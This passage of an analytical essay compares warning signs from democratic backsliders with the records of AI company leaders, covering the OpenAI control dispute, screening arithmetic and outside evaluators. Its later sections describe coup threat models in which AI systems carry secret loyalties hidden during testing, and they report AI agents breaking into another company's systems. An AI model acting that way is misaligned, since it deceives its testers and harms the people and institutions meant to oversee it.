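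The one-year window causes errors in both directions. The AKP spent its first years in office passing reforms that the European Union wanted. If Turkey's democracy score did not fall in 2003, the table counts the party's 2002 victory as correctly judged safe, although its leader went on to dismantle most of the checks on his power. An anti-pluralist party that waited until its third year to attack the courts would count as a false alarm. Medzihorsky and Lindberg repeated the regressions for the second and third years after the election and reached the same conclusions. Three years is still too short to capture Erdoğan's case, because the referendum that changed Turkey's highest judicial bodies came eight years after his party's first victory.

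The index also rates parties, whereas concealed ambition belongs to a person. Erdoğan and Abdullah Gül shared one rating in 2002 but behaved very differently as presidents. Kais Saied, who won Tunisia's presidency as an independent in 2019 and shut down its parliament two years later, had no party to rate. In *Charismatic Leaders and Democratic Backsliding*, Klašnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) instead measure leaders in democracies between 1950 and 2020. They find that charismatic leaders are associated with democratic breakdown and with parties that become less liberal, and they argue that such leaders come to dominate their own parties. This helps explain who can get away with attacking democracy, but charisma is not evidence that a person secretly wants unchecked power, since many committed democrats are charismatic too.

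Other flaws make the index look worse than it is. Medzihorsky and Lindberg point out that some anti-pluralists hide their views, some end up in coalitions that restrain them, and some moderates talk tough because it is popular. All three weaken the measured link between what parties say and what they do, yet the researchers still found a strong link. They conclude that most leaders who attack democracy give a warning first. That is fair for the whole sample, since 61% is a majority, but the table does not establish it for leaders who have never held power.

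### What backsliding leaders campaigned on

Carothers and Hartnett took a more direct approach. They chose twelve countries whose democracies had declined in the previous twenty years and looked at the election that brought the responsible leader or party to power. They wanted to know whether voters had knowingly chosen an antidemocratic candidate. In only three of the twelve cases had the winner promised systemic antidemocratic action during the campaign:

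- Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines (2016) promised to extend nationwide the methods he had used as mayor of Davao City, where he had ordered killings of suspected criminals. He also threatened to disband Congress if it got in his way.
- Donald Trump (2016) led crowds in calling for his opponent's imprisonment and said he would respect the result if he won.
- Jair Bolsonaro (2018), a well-known apologist for Brazil's military dictatorship, said he would wipe his opponents "off the map".

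Even these three did not propose to abolish democracy, and their threats were part of much broader platforms.

Three in twelve, or 25%, is far below 61%. But Carothers and Hartnett also describe what several of the other winners had done before the campaign, so the winners can be sorted into finer categories.

| Before the decisive election | Leader or party |
|---|---|
| Promised antidemocratic action in the campaign | Duterte, Trump, Bolsonaro |
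| Had an undemocratic past but campaigned on other things | Ortega, Modi, López Obrador, Bukele, Law and Justice |
| Had a blemished record but a better one than the main rival | Awami League (Bangladesh) |
| No undemocratic past mentioned | Erdoğan, Orbán, Saied |

The candidates in the second group had warning signs in their records that voters would have missed if they looked only at campaign promises. Andrés Manuel López Obrador had refused to concede an earlier defeat. Nayib Bukele, as mayor of San Salvador, had ordered cyberattacks on newspapers that criticised him. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, had praised the way Orbán governed and said he wanted the same for Poland, but his party hid these views during the 2015 campaign.

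Counting the second group raises the share with some visible sign to eight in twelve, or 67%. Adding the Awami League, which had at times encouraged violence among its supporters, raises it to 75%. One could also add Erdoğan, given what he said about democracy and sharia as mayor. But each addition lowers the standard, and a lower standard would also include more politicians who never attacked a court or an election. Carothers and Hartnett studied only countries where democracy declined, so they cannot say how many more.

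Their sample is also small and not random. They picked twelve of roughly 25 to 40 backsliding countries to include the most prominent cases and a variety of regions, incomes and sizes. Even in a random sample, three cases of twelve would be compatible with a true share from about 9% to 53%.

A visible flaw in one side's record was not always a good reason to vote for the other side. In Bangladesh in 2008, the Awami League's main rival had ruled by decree and rigged by-elections in the 1990s. In Tunisia, Saied was a constitutional scholar who promised to give local governments more power and voters the right to recall officials. His opponent in the runoff had been close to the former dictator. A Tunisian who carefully applied Linz's test to both men might well have chosen Saied.

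### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they count different things. The experts behind the index judged how a party's leaders had spoken and behaved on any occasion before the election, while Carothers and Hartnett looked at what the winner had campaigned on. In 2015, for example, Law and Justice was well above the index's cut-off but did not run on an antidemocratic platform. Both descriptions of the party are accurate. The studies agree about the AKP of 2002, which both treat as a party that gave no clear warning.

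The two studies also cover different populations. Almost all the winners that Carothers and Hartnett examined were taking power from someone else, and each country counts once. The index also includes re-elected governments, and it counts a country several times if the country declined over several terms. Anti-pluralism is easier to see once a leader is in office, so the index would probably have a higher detection rate even if both studies had applied the same standard.

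A defensible estimate is that between a quarter and three-fifths of elected leaders who went on to weaken democracy had given a clear public warning before they first took power. The lower figure counts only explicit campaign promises, which is too strict because voters can also look at a candidate's past. The upper figure is the index's detection rate. Hindsight and re-elected governments have probably raised that rate by more than the wrongly attributed misses lower it. About half is a reasonable single guess, though neither study measures the share directly.

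The rate of false alarms is less certain. The only figure is the index's 20%, which comes from the same mixture of newcomers and governments with a record. Signs as blatant as Duterte's threat to disband Congress presumably produce far fewer false alarms, but only a minority of the leaders we would want to identify show them. Looking for any undemocratic episode in a candidate's past might identify three-quarters of those leaders, but nobody has counted how many harmless politicians it would wrongly flag.

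## What AI company leaders said early and did later

The heads of the leading AI companies don't run election campaigns that anyone could rate, but several of them said years ago who should control advanced AI and how carefully they would build it, and later did something different. Much of OpenAI's early private correspondence became public because its co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024.

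Wanting a majority of a company's shares is an ordinary commercial ambition, and a founder who gets them is still constrained by courts, regulators and competitors. OpenAI's founders feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work at least as well as people, would make whoever controlled it too powerful to restrain.

### What OpenAI promised in 2015

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote in a draft of the launch announcement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The draft is in the *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong of court exhibits and company posts.

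In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". If it was unclear what that meant, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The five would limit one another's power, but the plan gave nobody else a say. The founders could therefore sincerely oppose concentrated power and still expect to make the final decisions themselves.

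They also had private reservations about openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to the others that the laboratory should share less as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Two months later another co-founder, Greg Brockman, prepared an answer for Wired magazine which said that giving research away might not be the best approach in the long run, but did not mention recruitment. This was a mild case of telling different audiences different things, since he planned to disclose the most important part, that the openness might not last.

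### The emails of 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they would need billions of dollars for computing. Musk told Brockman in July that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. The four men then spent about six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

In late August, Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the laboratory. According to her notes, their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company shared after two or three years, whatever happened to them. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

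Musk made a detailed offer on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. His share of the seats would fall from four in seven (57%) to four in sixteen (25%), which he called his minimum comfort level.

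The offer had a weakness that nobody discusses in the published emails. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's promise to give up control may have been sincere, but his four directors could have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as they liked. His co-founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would have left him with his majority.

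On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. OpenAI (2024) later published it in full. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want this, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They feared that as AGI came closer he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". They thought that his aim might form, or harden, once he had the power, and did not accuse him of hiding a plan. They did not want a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to.

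Sutskever and Brockman also criticized Altman in the same email. They credited him with holding firm on control when they had been ready to drop the question. But they wrote that they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and that his reasons kept changing. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". Altman was then considering a run for governor of California, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026).

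They also shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. Musk had written the year before that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain no evidence for this suspicion about Hassabis, who was not in the conversation and had no chance to answer.

Finally, Sutskever and Brockman criticised themselves. They had not raised their concerns earlier because they were afraid of losing their partners, which is preference falsification in Kuran's sense. The prospect of a financial return within two or three years had also influenced them. They had not pressed the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough.

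Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later, according to Zilis, Altman told her he had lost much of his trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and needed ten days away to think.

These emails are unusually good evidence because the people writing them did not know how things would turn out. They show that two well-placed colleagues distrusted both men's wish for control before OpenAI was rich or famous, but not that the distrust was justified. All four were bargaining over shares and titles, so each had a reason to describe the other side as dangerous.

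### From the Charter to a public benefit corporation

In the Charter it published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and said that its primary duty was to humanity. It did not promise in the Charter to remain a pure nonprofit. Zilis's notes from two weeks earlier show that Altman was already working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the money put in.

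| Year | Legal form | Limit on investors' returns | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | No investors | The nonprofit's board |
| 2019 | "Capped-profit" company under the nonprofit | 100 times the investment in the first round | The nonprofit's board |
| 2025 | Public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose | None | The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation |

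Musk believes OpenAI's leaders deceived him. In October 2022 he called the company's $20 billion valuation "a bait and switch". His best evidence comes from Brockman's journal for November 2017. In September, Brockman and Sutskever had told Zilis that they would like to continue with the nonprofit. Six weeks later, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

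OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and gives the company's explanation. Musk had demanded that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and they did not accept because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then convert the company without him. OpenAI also says that Musk's staff knew what Brockman and Sutskever preferred. Both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit, but even in OpenAI's version Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him in the end. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". This may have been true, since they had by then agreed to try raising donations first, but it left out what Brockman had wanted in November.

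The journal is evidence of a partly hidden commercial aim in late 2017, but not of one in 2015. In November 2015, Altman planned a nonprofit, while Musk thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. Founders who secretly wanted a for-profit company could have agreed with Musk.

OpenAI says it could not raise enough money as a nonprofit, and that its 2019 structure let it take investment while the nonprofit stayed in charge. This fits the timing well, since computing costs kept rising and Google was far richer. But the need for money explains why OpenAI sought investors better than it explains each later change in their favour. In 2022 Altman defended the capped-profit structure to Musk partly by arguing that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it, but in 2025 the company gave its investors ordinary shares.

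OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds, as they say they did about the need for a for-profit arm. Any such change is hard to separate from the pressure to raise money, because people who need to raise billions readily come to believe that doing so is right.

None of these readings of the for-profit shift requires that OpenAI aimed to escape all checks. Public officials could still restrain the company. In December 2024 it planned to take control away from the nonprofit, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

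### The dismissal of Altman and the trial

Altman's dealings with OpenAI's board are more relevant to power than the company's legal form is. In June 2023 he told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. In November the board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. A law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

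At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in Oakland in April and May 2026, witnesses testified about why the board had acted. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker*). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and she said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports further testimony that Altman had resisted the board's oversight.

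Altman told the court he believed he was a truthful person, though surely not at every moment of his life. Murati now runs a rival company, and Sutskever voted for Altman's return and said he regretted removing him. If Murati's account is right, Altman evaded a safety check, which is more serious than wanting to make money. But a manager might do the same to ship a product on time, without wanting to be free of courts and governments.

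Altman in turn testified that Musk had once asked for 90% of the equity and had always insisted on a majority. When his co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said he had not thought about it much but that it might pass to his children. He promised to reduce his control over time but would not commit to this in writing, according to The Irish Times. Altman did not believe the promise, because in his experience founders of successful companies rarely give up power. Sutskever gave a more ordinary explanation, that Musk felt his other businesses had suffered when he gave up some control. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, added that a group led by Musk's own AI company had tried to buy OpenAI in February 2025, six months after Musk sued to defend its charitable purpose.

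On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on his allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). An antitrust claim was still unresolved when the verdict came, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

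No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission. But the verdict that Musk sued too late bears on whether they concealed the change. The time limit for suing over a breach of charitable trust was three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury therefore found, in effect, that Musk knew enough to sue by the summer of 2021, or should have. He replied that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from seeing it stolen.

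### Musk's call for a pause

Musk has warned about AI since at least 2014, when he compared developing it to summoning a demon. In April 2016 he wrote that no single company or person should control it, and that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI for this reason. In September 2017 he asked for initial control of the for-profit version of OpenAI.

In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. xAI released its first chatbot that November.

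Critics think Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause to slow down rivals while he caught up. The dates are compatible with this. A pause would have barely affected xAI, which had no model of the kind the letter covered to stop training, so signing was weak evidence of sincerity. Musk said in July 2023 that he would still pause AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would try to build a safer version himself. He can't have reached this view only after the letter failed, since xAI already existed. But he could consistently have wanted everyone to stop while preparing to compete if they didn't.

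The competitive explanation is also plausible. ChatGPT had just shown how valuable the field was, and Musk no longer had any influence over OpenAI, the company that made it. If Musk believed he would be a better guardian of AI than Altman or Google, that would explain his warnings, the new company, and why he wanted control in 2017. Such a belief can be sincere and still dangerous, because a person who holds it will see limits on himself as a risk to everyone else.

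### Anthropic's promise to stop

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

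Anthropic says that stopping alone would not make anyone safer if less careful developers carried on. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had larger rivals. By 2026, the race had become faster and far more lucrative, and governments had not imposed the binding rules that might have held everyone to the same standard. Anthropic's leaders may have learned from this that their earlier policy would not work. They may also have found a pause too expensive once they might actually have to make one, and either reason would have led to the same new policy.

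A third possibility is that Anthropic never meant to keep the promise and made it to attract staff and reassure regulators. No public evidence shows this. The first version of the policy already contained an exception for extreme emergencies, and by late 2024 the policy said that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without them. Anthropic loosened the promise publicly and in stages, as one would expect if it was responding to competition, but a company that had planned to drop the promise could have done the same.

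Anthropic wrote the policy and judged its own compliance, so the pledge was easy to reverse and never a strong signal. A better signal is the trust that can elect a majority of the company's directors and whose members own no shares in it, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. Removing a limit that a company set for itself gives it more freedom to act, but the law, its directors and its customers still constrain it as they did before.

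### Meta and open models

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies should release their models for anyone to download and modify. He said this would prevent a few companies from concentrating power over AI. He also acknowledged Meta's own interests, saying that it did not want to depend on a competitor's technology and that giving models away cost it little because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

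A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model, but that August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, as an open one.

Money explains this change well. The 2024 argument for openness depended on models being a cost that Meta wanted to share, and it weakened as Meta spent far more on them and wanted a return. Zuckerberg himself attributes the caution to safety. In April 2024 he told an interviewer that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities changed in a way that made this irresponsible. If he believes they have, he is applying a condition he stated in advance. A suspicious reading is that openness was always a tactic for a company that was behind, but he admitted enough of this at the time that it was hardly hidden.

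Meta also discloses Zuckerberg's personal power in its filings. He has held a majority of the votes since before the company went public in 2012, so other shareholders cannot remove him. Anyone worried about one man's control of an AI company would learn more from the share structure than from the essay.

### Why insiders say so little

The OpenAI record is unusual because employees who leave an AI company often have strong reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

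Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published incorporation papers, signed by Altman, that gave the company the power to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms also bound the company. That July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and also released the people who had signed them.

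While such terms were in force, outsiders could learn as little from a former employee's silence as from the silence of a politician's frightened colleagues. The few who spoke could bear the loss or minded it least, so they were not typical. Withdrawing the terms removed the legal threat, but former employees who still own shares lose money if their criticism lowers the price. They are also still bound by ordinary confidentiality, which may cover the documents that would support what they say.

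Murati's sworn testimony, Brockman's journal and most of the 2017 emails became public only because of a lawsuit. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind have not had to disclose comparable records of what their leaders said to one another about control. OpenAI's leaders look more ambitious and less candid than their rivals partly because far more of their private correspondence is public. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who might see more than the public does, but the evaluators' task is to examine safety, not the founders' motives.

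## How well a screen of AI leaders could work

Boards, investors, governments and staff all help decide how much power the head of an AI company has. Any of them could weigh that person's record before granting more power, but none has a tested way of telling who is dangerous. Expert ratings of political parties are the closest thing to a tested method, and their error rates give a rough idea of how well a screen of AI leaders might work.

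### Who could screen, and at which decisions

A board appoints the chief executive and can usually dismiss them. Its power may be weaker than it looks, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when most of the staff sided with Altman. At Meta, the other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg. Investors have the most influence when a company is young and short of money, but that is also when they know least about its founder. Later investors can see a longer record, but they are investing in that founder's success. Staff know more about the founder than investors do, and a company cannot easily replace its best researchers, but many staff also own shares.

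Governments can screen when they buy AI systems or approve a company's restructuring. They can also act on what a company has done without judging anyone's character. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over some 80 incidents that, according to the state's attorney general, showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. A court can test these allegations against logs and documents, but it could hardly do the same with a claim that a founder secretly wants to rule.

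Screening probably works best when a leader asks for something, such as shares with extra votes, the removal of a director, an exemption from a safety review, or sole access to an unreleased model. The people deciding can refuse the request, which is much less drastic than dismissing the leader, and learn from how the leader reacts.

### Twenty leaders, two with the ambition

Suppose 20 people lead the organisations with the most advanced AI, and two of them already want power without effective checks. Suppose also that a screen works as well on them as the Anti-Pluralism Index did on parties that won elections, so it flags 61% of the people who want such power and 20% of those who don't.

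On average, the screen catches 1.2 of the two and wrongly flags 3.6 of the other 18, so three-quarters of the people it flags are harmless. If it catches each of the two independently, it catches both 37% of the time and neither 15% of the time.

The result changes a good deal with the number of ambitious leaders in the group:

| Leaders with the ambition, of 20 | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged leader has it | Chance that a cleared leader has it |
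|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 14% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 25% | 5% |
| 6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 57% | 17% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether any of them is close. People who fight to run such a company may want control more than most people do, which would raise the base rate. But wanting to run a company is very different from wanting to escape courts and elections, and very few executives may want both.

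The 61% is probably too high as well, since re-elected governments helped raise it. If the screen caught only half of the ambitious leaders, it would find one of the two, and the chance that a flagged leader had the ambition would fall from 25% to 22%.

### Whether the political rates transfer

Even in politics, the index rated how a party's leaders spoke and behaved, not how ambitious they were. One could write similar questions about a founder. Does this person accept that others can dismiss them? What happens to employees who object? Have they kept a limit on themselves when it worked against their interests? These questions seem sensible, but the questionnaire's error rates will be unknown until someone tests it on people whose later conduct is on record.

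Raters would have plenty of material, since many founders have given interviews and posted online for a decade or more, far longer than Russians had to study Putin. But no head of an AI company has seized a state, so there are no outcomes to check the ratings against. Even if 20 of them had each had a real opportunity and none had taken it, the true share willing to do so could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate a group of 20 would include no willing person about one time in twenty. In fact, none of them has clearly had the opportunity, so their good behaviour so far is even weaker evidence.

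The route to power would also differ. An elected leader who wants to escape control has to attack courts and newspapers in public, and needs voters, officials and police to go along. A company founder might need few of these people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, argue that very capable AI could let a tiny group seize power even in an established democracy, because AI systems could do work that now requires the cooperation of thousands of people. Political warning signs such as demonising opponents mostly concern how a leader mobilises supporters, so a leader who doesn't need supporters has no reason to show these signs.

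Founders would also adapt to a screen that had consequences for them. If a board or a government published its criteria, anyone with something to hide could learn to meet them, much as growing parties learn to sound moderate. Suppose this halved the detection rate to about 30% and left the false alarm rate at 20%. A flagged leader in the group of 20 would then have a 14% chance of having the ambition, only slightly above the 10% chance before screening. Keeping the criteria secret would slow this adaptation, but it would also let the screeners punish people they dislike without explaining why.

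The political evidence fits heads of state much better, since they come to power in the way the index was built to study. A president who gains control of advanced AI still has a party, a campaign and often a record in office. But the old error rates may not hold. If a head of state could replace reluctant officials with obedient AI systems, institutions would restrain fewer of the leaders the index flags, and some false alarms would become correct warnings. It would therefore be odd to screen the founders but exempt the governments that supervise them. The index classed the US Republican Party as anti-pluralist in 2016, and its candidate, who won the presidency that year, is now in office again and oversees American AI policy.

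### When a suspicion is enough to act on

A screen only produces a probability, and someone still has to decide what to do with it. The usual rule is to act if

p × A > C

Here p is the probability that the leader has the ambition, A is the loss that acting would avert if so, and C is the total loss from acting, including the harm done if the leader is innocent. A measure is worthwhile only if p is at least C / A, so more drastic measures need stronger evidence.

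In the following invented figures, a successful seizure of power would cost society 1,000.

| Measure | Cost for each leader | Loss averted if the leader has the ambition | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine limit, such as a second signature for access to the strongest model | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Closer scrutiny by outsiders | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Removal | 300 | 700 | 43% |

If two of 20 leaders are ambitious, a flagged leader has a 25% chance of being one of them. That is high enough to justify closer scrutiny but well short of justifying removal. A cleared leader has a 5% chance, which justifies the routine limit but not closer scrutiny.

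The rule as written leaves out the successor, which matters most when the stakes are enormous. A value of 1,000 could be considered absurdly low for the loss of self-government, perhaps for good. If one multiplies the losses by 100 and leaves the costs alone, the rule seems to justify removing all 20 leaders, including the ones the screen cleared. But if the successor is an average member of the group, replacing a flagged leader lowers the risk from 25% to 10%, and replacing a cleared one raises it from 5% to 10%. The successor may well be worse than average, because a fight for control of a powerful company attracts people who want control. Very high stakes therefore make the cost of a dismissal less important than who would hold the power afterwards, and they are a better argument for reducing the power of the post than for removing every leader.

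A limit should apply to every leader if even those who pass the screen are risky enough to justify it. On the same figures, imposing the routine limit on all 20 leaders causes losses of 40 and averts losses of 200, a net gain of 160. Imposing it only on the flagged leaders causes losses of about 10 and averts about 122, a net gain of 112. The selective limit gains less because it leaves out the 0.8 ambitious leaders whom the screen missed. If the limit caused a loss of 10 per leader instead of 2, the universal version would only break even, while the selective one would still gain about 74.

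Founders can also accept a universal limit without losing face, because accepting it doesn't imply that they are under suspicion, and nobody can avoid it by giving better interviews. The arithmetic doesn't include either advantage.

### Limits that would work on anyone

The proposals in *AI-Enabled Coups* are mostly of this kind. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The people who build a system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide during testing and act on once an army had adopted the system. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI capabilities in strategy, hacking and weapons design for themselves.

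To counter these, they propose that AI developers write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The written rules are the easiest part to adopt and the weakest evidence of good faith. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A sincere company would want such a rule, but a leader planning to train a private version without it could publish the same document. The rule constrains such a leader only if other people can check which versions exist and who uses them.

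Sharing capabilities would be a costly signal, as the term is used for political leaders, because someone who wants unchecked power would be giving up the advantage they needed. But sharing is also risky for sincere leaders, since a dangerous capability is easier to steal or abuse when more people have it. A founder who refuses may be worried about bioterrorists, so refusing would be much weaker evidence about their intentions than agreeing.

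Buying AI systems from several suppliers doesn't require any founder's cooperation. A system with a hidden loyalty would then have to overcome systems built by other companies. This protection depends on how independent the suppliers are, and it would fail if they used the same underlying model or if the head of state controlled all of them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An audit for secret loyalties needs people who can see how a company trains its models. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, Reuters reported that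 both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

Anthropic then gave way on the main point and granted six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

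Only METR has these rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic chose METR, just as OpenAI chose its assessors, and either company could presumably choose someone else next time.

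Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says big banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory.

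OpenAI announced its own arrangement in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR and three other groups:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, to test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to test the monitoring system.
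- Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms of the assessments are narrower than Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessment team and choose which staff the team meets. It also reports that OpenAI admits in a footnote that METR's work will be less extensive than METR proposed. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI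 replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and points out that no one forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

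For anyone worried about a leader's ambitions, the limits on talking to staff matter more than the limits on computer access. Most of what the public knows about the 2017 struggle for control at OpenAI comes from private messages and notes. An employee who had received a troubling instruction from the chief executive would now find it hard to tell Apollo in confidence, because if someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

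Apollo's test could also miss a model's secret loyalty to one executive, the kind of loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear. Apollo asks whether a model might subvert its developers' intentions, but a developer would have intended this loyalty. Apollo might still find it in the training data and records it will see, if the assessors look for it and the executive has not hidden the relevant training run from them.

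The two agreements do not show that one company's leaders are more ambitious than the other's. A founder with a plot to hide would resist private interviews, but so would one who feared leaks to competitors. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to a signal that insincere leaders would struggle to fake, because an evaluator with broad access and the right to publish could expose anyone building a secretly loyal model. The signal would be stronger if Anthropic could not withdraw the terms. Both companies were also under pressure when they made the agreements. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions by its own models, so even insincere leaders had good reason to promise openness that autumn.

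It is also unclear how much evaluators can absorb once they have access. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers.

### The White House accord

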